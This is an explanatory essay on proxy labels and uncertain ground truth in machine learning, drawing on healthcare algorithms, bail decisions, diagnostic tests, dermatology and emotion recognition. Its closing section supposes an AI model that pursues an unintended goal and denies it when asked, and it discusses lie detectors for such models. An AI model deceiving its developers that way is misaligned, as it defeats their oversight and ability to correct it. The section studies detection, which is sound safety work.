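X and Z both have arrows to D, because a judge reads the file and also sees the defendant. The target Y\* has an arrow to the label Y, because people who commit crimes are more likely to be arrested. X and Z are also linked to Y\* and Y, but the direction of those links varies. For instance, a disease can cause the entries in a patient's medical history, or the history can help cause the disease.

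Four of the five biases in the table below can arise only when an arrow runs from D to both Y\* and Y. The first can arise with or without it. Medical treatment has this arrow, because treating a patient changes both how ill the patient becomes and what is recorded. Some tasks don't have it. For example, guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar doesn't change how many there are.

| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
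|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | A court records arrests and wants to know about crimes |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A patient survives because of the treatment |
| Selective labels | The outcome becomes known only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended |
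| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on what people were like, so some groups are over- or under-represented in the records | Judges released few people with long criminal records |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | The judge heard the defendant threaten a witness |

Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people work with models. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions don't affect outcomes. In such an experiment, overriding a model that agreed with the label counts as a mistake, but the person may have been right if the label is a poor proxy for the target.

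### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because its label was the cost of their care. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint the study for data-science students with a commentary by Kusner and Loftus, who note that patients who cannot get treatment will have lower costs.

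Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later health, whereas outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's output. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if it was above the 55th.

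The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The two groups went on to have similar costs, so the software was fair when judged by its label. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across scores, they also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

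Cost was not a consistent measure of illness across racial groups because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than White patients who were equally ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients' average cost was still higher overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more active chronic conditions, at 1.9 against 1.2. A developer who looked only at average spending would have seen more money going to the sicker group and might have missed the problem.

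All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, jobs that make it hard to attend appointments, discrimination, and a distrust of doctors that some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. The patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. The hospital data can't show how much each of these reasons contributes to the gap in costs.

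To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a version of the algorithm in which equal scores meant equal health. The simulation repeatedly replaced a White patient above the automatic threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% measures how large the gap was, and it would be a mistake to expect that much from a better label. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, information that no software has in advance. As the paper describes it, the simulation also moved places in one direction only, so a very ill White patient just below the threshold could not gain one.

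### What a different label changed

The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models with the same inputs and method on two thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Changing the label from total cost to chronic-condition flare-ups nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

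The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting costs. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on costs. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict costs. This programme was partly meant to save money, so cost was a defensible target, and the Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction as a measure when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms.

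Doctors did little, if anything, to correct the scores. They enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The paper concludes that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but it also reports a P value of 0.83 for this difference, so chance could easily explain it. If the doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. Doctors who knew what to look for could therefore have corrected much of the bias without a new algorithm.

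The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the count when a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients, though sicker, made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). If they had more undiagnosed illness as a result, the count understates the gap. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings are better in this respect because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although someone still has to take them.

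Illness also differs from what the developers needed to predict, which was how much each patient would benefit from a place in the programme. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and then used cost to stand for need. Obermeyer and colleagues examined only the step from need to cost. A patient may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, and even a perfectly accurate record of illness would not show this. That would require knowing how the same patient would fare with the programme and without it.

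### Outcomes that a decision kept out of the records

A court finds out whether the police arrest a defendant again only if it releases the defendant before trial, so nobody learns what would have happened if it had released the defendants it jailed. Likewise, a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. Labels that exist for only some of the possible decisions are called selective labels.

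Missing labels usually aren't missing at random. If they were, they would do little harm. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half come to court with a relative who offers them a room and a job, and the others come alone. If released, 10% of the supported defendants and 50% of the others would be arrested again. The judge notices the relatives, releases all the supported defendants and jails everyone else.

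The court now has 500 outcomes, of which 50 are arrests. A model given only the files learns that people with this file have a 10% risk. The true figure is 30%, as the court would discover if it trusted the model and released all 1,000. The held-out test set can't reveal the mistake, because it too contains only people whom the judge released. The judge used information missing from the files to pick lower-risk people for release, which biased the data. If the judge had tossed a coin instead, the released half would have been representative and the model would have learned the right figure.

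Guerdan and colleagues list several ways around the problem, each relying on an assumption that can't be fully confirmed from the records. A method by Lakkaraju and colleagues assumes that some decision-makers accept more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 900 out of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 700 out of 1,000. Police later arrest 105 of the people the strict judge released. To test a model, researchers can have it choose the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as jailed. That leaves 700 people whose outcomes the court knows. If only 70 of them were arrested again, the lenient judge and the model together did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

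The random assignment matters because otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier cases. The court can use the comparison only to test what happens if it jails more people than the lenient judge did, because it has no outcomes for the 100 whom even that judge kept in jail. The method also only tests the model and doesn't fill in the labels missing from its training data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues fill some of the gaps in the labels with expert decisions, in cases where experts would consistently decide the same way. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the model learns to treat that kind as high-risk. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they know something. But the method also copies any prejudice they share, and we can't tell from their agreement alone whether it comes from knowledge or prejudice.

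### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the bail example the outcome is missing. An outcome can also be recorded correctly and still not be what the people using the model need to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a well-known case from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. He trained a neural network on records of which patients had died, and it predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86.

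Another algorithm, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors told the team the likely reason. They knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The aggressive treatment patients received there worked well enough that those with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

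A hypothetical example shows how the label misleads. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients would die with ordinary care. If every asthma patient gets intensive care and the others get ordinary care, the records will show 5% deaths among asthma patients and 10% among the rest. A model that learns these rates is accurate for patients treated this way. But if the hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, it will send the asthma patients home first, and their death rate will rise above 5% because they no longer get intensive care.

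In the usual notation, Y¹ is the outcome that a patient would have with the treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it. D is 1 if the patient was treated and 0 if not. The records contain

Y = D · Y¹ + (1 − D) · Y⁰

so each patient contributes one of the two outcomes and never both. For the asthma patients the label is always Y¹, and for the others it is always Y⁰. A model trained on Y compares one group's outcomes under intensive care with another group's outcomes under ordinary care.

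According to Guerdan and colleagues, Coston and colleagues showed that this kind of mistake is systematic. Models trained on observed outcomes underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to help, because the help improved their recorded outcomes. These people may therefore be the first to lose it.

### When the target is something that did not happen

Tal calls the problem target specification bias. It arises when the labels capture a variable other than the one decision-makers have in mind, usually because they want to know the outcome under conditions that did not occur. In the pneumonia case, the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died given the care each patient received.

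When medical costs stand in for illness, a developer can look for a label that measures illness more directly. No other label will help a developer who needs to know whether patients who received intensive care would have died without it. The records already show the right kind of outcome, but under different circumstances, and nobody can record what would have happened. Tal gives another example from skin cancer. Biopsies can be very reliable, but if Black patients are diagnosed later, a model that predicts biopsy results accurately will have learned the effects of those delays too. A doctor deciding whom to test wants to know what a prompt examination would find.

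Tal thinks that decision-makers in medicine are typically interested in hypothetical outcomes like these. That seems right for treatment decisions, but it isn't true of every hospital decision. A manager planning next winter's intensive-care beds wants to know what will happen if doctors carry on as usual, and the pneumonia model had the right labels for that purpose.

Knowing each patient's risk under the same care is also not quite enough for the decision that the pneumonia model was meant to support. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of dying if treated at home and 28% in hospital, and another has a 10% risk at home and 2% in hospital. The first patient has the higher risk in either place, but the last free bed would help the second more, lowering the risk by 8 percentage points rather than 2. Tal does mention that doctors may want to compare several treatments. That comparison seems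 to matter most here, since a bed should go to whoever gains most from it.

### What clockmakers do about it

The proposed remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. Gravity, magnetic fields and heat disturb every caesium atom in a laboratory. More than a dozen of the world's best clocks approximate the definition, and they tick at very slightly different rates.

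Physicists estimate how far each of these clocks departs from the definition, rather than treating one of them as correct. For example, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and use theory and statistics to predict how the clock would run at zero density. The uncertainty of that prediction becomes part of the clock's stated uncertainty. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of the best ones, they also allow for the better clock's errors.

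Tal wants developers of medical software to treat labels the same way. They would first write down the target, including everything that has to stay equal between patients. Then they would form and test hypotheses about how the real hospital departs from those conditions. Finally, they would report the model's accuracy relative to the target, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of how often it matches the labels. By this standard, a correction that moves asthma patients up the queue makes the model more accurate as well as fairer, even though it matches fewer labels.

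The first step takes little effort and might have been enough in the pneumonia case. Anyone who writes down the target as "risk of death with ordinary care" will want to know which patients received other care. The later steps are much harder for a hospital than for a clock laboratory. Physicists can change the density of the atoms and observe the effect, but, as Tal acknowledges, a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. If every asthma patient received intensive care, the records contain none who had ordinary care, and no statistical method can recover their risk of death with ordinary care from those records alone.

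The margin of uncertainty can then be very wide. In the bail example, the court knew that 50 of the 500 defendants it released were arrested, but not how many of the 500 it jailed would have been. If none of them would have been, the arrest rate for all 1,000 is 5%, and if all of them would have been, it is 55%. To get a narrower range, the court has to assume something about the people it jailed. Guerdan and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which works out how wrong such an assumption could be before the conclusion changes. They cite Fogliato and colleagues, who apply it to label errors by calculating how large the errors could be before a finding about fairness no longer holds. Sensitivity analysis seems to be about as close as most projects can get to the physicists' procedure without running an experiment.

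### Testing a proxy

Nobody can check a proxy label against its target on held-out data, because the data don't include the target. Social scientists have long had this difficulty with quantities such as intelligence and social status, and Jacobs and Wallach collected the tests social scientists use so that they could be applied in computing. One is a test of reliability, which a score that American school districts used to rate teachers failed badly. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

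The other seven concern validity. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the cost label mainly under content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. The remaining answers in the table are based on the hospital's figures and common sense.

| Test | Question | Medical cost as a label for illness |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the value stay the same if the patient's health does? | Probably, apart from one-off expenses |
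| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does the label include everything that belongs to the target, and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | Yes, on average |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else that it shouldn't? | Yes, access to care, and through it race |
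| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to make it? | Yes overall, but differently for Black and White patients |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the target? | Weakly: Black patients cost 12% more but had 58% more active conditions |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White ones |

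A check of content validity would have revealed the problem first, without any data. It requires someone to list what besides illness affects a patient's costs, and access to care would be near the top of most lists. Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the Oracle Test, that exposes the same problem by imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and looking for what could still go wrong. A perfect predictor of cost would give a low score to a very ill patient who never manages to see a doctor.

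This is still only a suspicion, and a developer could reply that the effect of access is probably small. Predictive validity settles the matter if one checks it separately for each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the illnesses of Black and White patients with equal scores. The cost label passes if one checks all patients together. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, which researchers have done in criminal justice and child welfare. The hospital's cost model would have done reasonably well on that test too, because it was good at finding patients with many chronic conditions, although it was worse at finding those who were Black.

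Jacobs and Wallach's argument about discriminant validity is less convincing. They say that only 18% of the patients selected for the programme were Black, which contradicts expectations given how much worse Black Americans' health is. But Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample, so the software selected them at a higher rate than other patients. A check for a link between score and race would have found one in the expected direction. The link was too weak, but seeing that requires knowing how much sicker the Black patients were, which again means comparing illness at equal scores.

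Checking consequential validity would have revealed the harm, but mostly after patients had missed out. Some would also say that it doesn't test measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe a kitchen designer who sets the worktop by the standing height of a client who uses a wheelchair. The height may be correct to the millimetre, but using it is a mistake. They include consequences because measures change the world they describe. When school districts began to fire teachers over test scores, teachers taught to the test, so the scores became a worse guide to teaching. A proxy can therefore pass every check before anyone acts on it and still fail later.

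Checking each group separately also requires someone to think of the right groups. Obermeyer and colleagues knew to compare patients by race, which the hospital had recorded. Patients who live two hours from the nearest clinic may also cost less than equally ill patients next door to it. If nobody compares patients by distance, the software will keep giving the distant ones low scores, even though it predicts their costs correctly.

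## Conditions and states that experts can only infer

A developer who distrusts medical cost as a label for illness can use blood pressure instead, because someone can measure it. When people say of another target that "even experts can't observe it", they may mean that experts can't see it in the data they are given, or that nobody can confirm it at all. An eye doctor can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but the patient's file records it, so a developer can train and check a model in the ordinary way. When a doctor suspects an infection that no available test can confirm, nobody has the answers needed to check a model that predicts it.

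### Sex in a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a British health study. The networks learned to predict several facts about each patient, including sex. The AUC for sex was 0.97, close to a perfect ranking, both on 12,026 UK Biobank patients and on 999 EyePACS patients not used in training. According to the paper, nobody had previously thought that such facts were present in retinal images or could be quantified from them.

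The training works because the loss doesn't depend on how the label was obtained. The studies had already recorded each patient's sex, so no doctor had to identify it from the photograph. A few records may be wrong, but clerical errors are random, and training can average them out. Högberg and colleagues describe the conundrum of using human labels to train and evaluate a model meant to surpass those same humans. The retina model avoids this because its labels didn't come from the eye doctors it surpassed.

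The same records make the model easy to check on new patients. The two test groups differed a good deal, since the UK Biobank patients were mostly White, the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic, and EyePACS clinics used several kinds of camera. But the networks had trained on other patients from both sources, so neither group tested them on data from a new source. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) later reported an AUC of 0.93 for sex from single photographs, and 0.95 from the average of the predictions for a patient's two eyes.

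It is much less clear how the model does this. Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that highlight the areas they rely on, and showed the highlighted images to eye doctors without telling them what the networks were predicting. When the networks predicted sex, the highlights fell mainly on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This shows which area the networks used, but not which feature within it. Researchers can still measure the model's accuracy without knowing the feature, because they can check each prediction against the records.

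The labels for smoking are weaker. UK Biobank participants answered questionnaires, so these labels are presumably self-reported. Poplin and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.71 for predicting smoking. The AUC may be low because smoking leaves little trace in the retina or because some smokers denied smoking, and we can't determine which from the AUC alone.

### Pain in an X-ray of the knee

Pain falls between these cases, because the patient can feel it but nobody else can check the patient's report. The usual label for a knee X-ray does not measure pain. It is a radiologist's grade of the visible arthritis damage, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago among white British patients. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with damaged knees feel very little while others have severe pain despite nearly normal X-rays. In the United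 States, Black patients also report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which led researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Emma Pierson and colleagues tested that explanation in 2021 by changing the label. They had X-rays of 4,172 American patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, along with each patient's answers to a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as fully straightening the leg. They used 25,049 of the X-rays to train a network to predict the patient's pain score from the image alone, without the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

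In that test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43% of it, or 4.7 times as much as the grade (95% confidence interval, 3.2 to 11.8). According to National Academies slides on the study, if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee and not in the head.

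That conclusion depends on the network having learned about knees rather than race. If a network can recognise race from an X-ray, it can predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with the joint. The team showed that the network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, so it had learned something besides race. But some of the 43% could still come from recognising race.

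In another experiment, the team trained a network on no Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologist's grade did, or about 20% of the gap. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team attributes the difference to more diverse training data, and that may well be right, since some painful features could be more common among Black patients. But 20% seems the safer estimate of how much of the gap is explained by what is visible in the knee.

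A patient's answers to a pain questionnaire are closer to the target than a radiologist's grade, because the patient is the one in pain. But two people who give the same answers may not feel the same pain, and the answers don't identify its cause. Pain could also change the knee over time, since someone whose knee hurts may walk less. The remaining 57% of the gap could come from stress, damage that the network missed, or differences in how people use the questionnaire.

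The network's prediction also can't replace asking patients about their pain. It accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. A doctor should therefore not use a low prediction to overrule a patient who says that a knee hurts. Pierson and colleagues had the opposite use in mind. When they replaced the grade with the network's score in a simulated rule for knee surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't show whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

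### Two tests and no reference standard

Doctors normally judge a new test against a reference standard, the best available test or judgement. For some diseases, only an autopsy is decisive, and for others the best test is too dangerous or expensive to use on everyone. Walter and Irwig, who reviewed methods for this problem, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard, meaning a reference standard that people trust completely. Umemneku Chikere (2020), in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*, warns that treating an imperfect standard as perfect can make the new test look either worse or better than it is.

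Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate the errors of both tests without knowing who is ill. It requires giving both tests to everyone in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each person has one of four combinations of results. Once we know how many people there are, three of the four counts determine the last one, so two populations give six independent counts. There are also six unknowns:

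- the share of people who are ill in each population (two numbers)
- each test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive (two numbers)
- each test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative (two numbers)

Suppose two clinics each give both tests to 1,000 people, with these results:

| Result | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 370 | 90 |
| Only test 1 positive | 80 | 80 |
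| Only test 2 positive | 180 | 180 |
| Both tests negative | 370 | 650 |

If the clinics took test 1 as the truth, test 2 would seem to catch 82% of ill people in clinic A (370 of 450) but only 53% in clinic B (90 of 170). The method shows that both figures are too low.

Let a and b be the shares of people who are ill in the two clinics. For each test, take the positive rate among ill people minus the positive rate among healthy people, and let K be the product of these two differences. If the tests' errors are independent, the only reason for them to agree more often than chance is that some people are ill and others aren't. In clinic A, 45% are positive on test 1, 55% on test 2 and 37% on both. In clinic B, the figures are 17%, 27% and 9%. This gives

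0.37 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1225 = a(1 − a)K

0.09 − 0.17 × 0.27 = 0.0441 = b(1 − b)K

The difference between the clinics gives a third equation:

(0.45 − 0.17) × (0.55 − 0.27) = 0.0784 = (a − b)²K

Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by the third gives 1 = (1 − a − b)/(a − b), so a = 0.5. The first equation then gives K = 0.49, and the third gives b = 0.1 or b = 0.9.

With b = 0.9, both tests would be positive more often in healthy people than in ill people, so anyone who believes the tests are better than useless can rule that value out. With b = 0.1, the share of ill people differs between the clinics by 0.4 and the positive rate on test 1 differs by 0.28. Ill people are therefore 70 percentage points more likely than healthy people to test positive on test 1 (0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7). Test 1 then has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and test 2 has a sensitivity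 of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

The method rests on three assumptions, which *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) calls the Hui-Walter paradigm. There must be at least two populations, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them, and the tests must err independently once we know whether a person is ill. The populations must also differ in how common the disease is, because otherwise a equals b and the third equation is of no use. The Dawid-Skene algorithm assumes the same kind of independence, but it needs only one population if there are three labellers.

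### When both tests miss the same patients

Now suppose that a fifth of the ill people in each clinic have a form of the disease that neither test can detect, so they test positive only as often as healthy people. The method still estimates sensitivities of 80% and 90%, but it estimates that only 40% of people are ill in clinic A and 8% in clinic B, because it in effect counts people with the undetectable form as healthy. In fact, 50% and 10% are ill, and the tests are positive for only 66% and 76% of them.

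Shared false alarms cause the reverse problem, because a harmless condition that sets off both tests will count as the disease. Neither mistake shows up in the counts, since six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly even when the assumptions are wrong. A third clinic would help somewhat, because there would be nine counts for seven unknowns and a poor fit would be a warning. But it wouldn't expose the undetectable fifth in this example, because both tests come back negative for those patients at every clinic.

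Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is harder to justify in their own example, which compared the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis, because both tests look for a hardened patch of skin on the arm two days later. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%.

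They could partly check this. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria, and the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. This close agreement suggests that shared misses were not a serious problem among these patients, but the tests could still have shared false alarms. These skin tests also react to infection with the bacterium, which many people carry without falling ill, so some of the 2.7% may have been infected but not ill. And a test might well be more sensitive in sanatorium patients than in people with milder infections, which would break the second assumption.

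### Skin conditions with several plausible diagnoses

In dermatology, a doctor can often send a skin sample to a laboratory for examination under a microscope. Doctors treat this examination as the gold standard, but *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that experts who do it reach only moderate agreement. Many datasets contain only photographs and opinions.

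*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines one such dataset. Each case has three photographs, and a model must choose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had listed the conditions they thought possible, from most to least likely. Earlier researchers had combined these lists by giving a condition one point each time it was ranked first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and had recorded the condition with the most points as the truth.

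One case in the paper shows how easily the label can change. Six dermatologists looked at a growth that might be a haemangioma, a benign tumour of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Five listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma. If tied conditions each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so the label would be haemangioma. If the dermatologist who put haemangioma second and melanoma third had swapped them, the scores would have been reversed and the label would have been melanoma.

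Stutz and colleagues replace the single winning condition with many random draws. Each draw gives a probability for every condition, based on the dermatologists' lists. A setting for how far to trust the dermatologists controls how much the draws vary. For each draw, they check whether the most likely condition is among the model's top three guesses. For the growth above, one model guessed haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another included both haemangioma and melanoma. If the label were haemangioma, both models would count as right. The first model was right in 70% of the draws and the second in 100%. With a different statistical method for combining the lists, the figures were 52% and 99%.

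The most likely condition was significantly uncertain for at least a quarter of cases in the whole test set. By comparison, only 178 of the 10,000 images in the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, had less than 99% certainty. At a medium level of trust, one skin model's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Lower trust reduced accuracy further, and accuracy was typically higher when measured against the traditional fixed labels than against the draws.

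The paper concludes that the older method overestimates performance, which is fair if the goal is to measure how often the model finds what the patient actually has. But the model's errors don't explain the whole drop. When two conditions are equally plausible, no single guess can be right in more than half of the draws. A difference between two models can also be meaningful even if it is smaller than the 4-point range, because a draw that lowers one model's score will often lower the other's too. To compare two models, developers need the range of the difference between the models' scores on the same draws.

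Stutz and colleagues found a larger effect when they evaluated more than the top diagnosis. They required each model's set of two or three best guesses to exactly match the set of two or three most likely conditions. Accuracy fell dramatically, and the ranking of the four models they tested changed. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. This makes it hard for a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on high-risk cases, because the labels often don't show which cases are high-risk.

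The paper distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which comes from careless or inexperienced labellers, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from too little information in the photographs. Better training for labellers can reduce only annotation uncertainty. In an informal exercise, two dermatologists discussed the most uncertain cases with the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images. The statistical method can't separate the two sources of uncertainty by itself.

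Uncertain labels also make it hard to tell whether a model is as good as an expert. If dermatologists are evenly split between two diagnoses, an expert's choice and a coin toss will each match the recorded diagnosis about half the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that experts can achieve high accuracy only where the reference answers are highly certain. Matching an expert's accuracy on uncertain cases may therefore be weak evidence of a model's expertise.

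The choice of cases can add to this. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared AI models with individual dermatologists, which required three separate opinions on each case. The researchers could use only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists considered good enough to grade. These 78 had more possible diagnoses and a weaker consensus than the 240 left out, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. The comparison therefore used cases on which it is especially hard for any model or dermatologist to do better than the others.

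### Feelings and faces

Dermatologists agree that there is a condition to find, but emotion researchers disagree even about whether a face reliably shows what a person feels. According to an influential theory associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, have characteristic expressions that people everywhere share. If so, a photograph of a face could give reliable information about something inside the person, much as a photograph of a retina does.

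In the 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues accepted that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or having a stomach ache. The reviewers concluded that a scowl or smile is not enough to infer what someone feels. Barrett told a reporter that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time on average.

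How often people scowl when they aren't angry matters just as much. Suppose 10% of people are angry, 30% of angry people scowl, and 10% of the others do. Out of 1,000 people, 30 are angry and scowling, and 90 scowl without being angry. A scowl therefore raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%, but three out of four scowling people are not angry.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues, who defend a broader version of the basic-emotion view, replied in the same journal. They argued that the debate had focused too much on six emotions and a matching set of facial poses. They think people express more than twenty emotions, often in blends, through the voice and body as well as the face. Even if one pose is a poor sign of anger, other behavior could still be a good one. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and others published a study of 6 million videos from 144 countries, which found that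 particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

That study is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But it used a network trained on human raters' judgements to identify the expressions, and nobody recorded what the people in the videos felt. A developer who accepts the reply in full still needs a label for the feeling itself, and each of the usual sources records something else:

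| Source of the label | What it records | How it can differ from the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who look at a face | What the face looks like to them | The person is concentrating and looks angry |
| Words used in a web search | What someone wrote near the picture | The caption is a joke |
| Instructions to an actor | What the actor tried to show | The actor feels nothing of the kind |
| The situation, such as a sad film | What most people would feel | This viewer is bored |
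| The person's own report | What the person says | The person is embarrassed or unsure |

Many systems use the first two. AffectNet, a widely used collection from 2017, contains about a million faces that its makers found by searching the web for emotion words in six languages. Annotators labelled about 450,000 of them by hand. Two annotators who labelled the same pictures agreed on about 61% of them. Averaging more annotators' labels would give a better estimate of how a face looks to people, which is a good target for someone who animates cartoon characters. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant is nervous would be using that estimate as a proxy, so the validity tests for medical costs apply here too. The hardest test to pass would be agreement with an established measure, since the main candidate for that measure is the applicant's own report.

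In EmoNet-Face, a 2025 benchmark, experts label artificially generated faces with 40 categories of emotion. Generating the faces makes it possible to balance age, sex and ethnicity, and avoids using photographs of real people without their consent. Because the faces don't belong to real people who could feel an emotion, the labels can only describe how the faces look.

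## Labelling lies told by AI systems

Researchers who want to detect lies told by AI systems need labels that record what a language model believed, and perhaps what it was trying to achieve, when it wrote a sentence. They have less experience to draw on than people who label a face "angry", who know from their own lives what anger is.

Researchers want a lie detector for AI systems because developers can only correct faults they know about. A model might pursue a goal its developers never intended and deny it when asked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong hope for such a detector. The weak hope is that it will be one tool among many, so it only has to pick up something that often accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it will support claims about particular beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain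 goal. A developer could use that claim to argue that the model is safe to release.

If a lie detector's alarm can delay a release, the developer needs to know how often the detector flags honest answers and how often it misses lies. To measure these rates, the developer needs some answers already known to be lies and others known to be honest.

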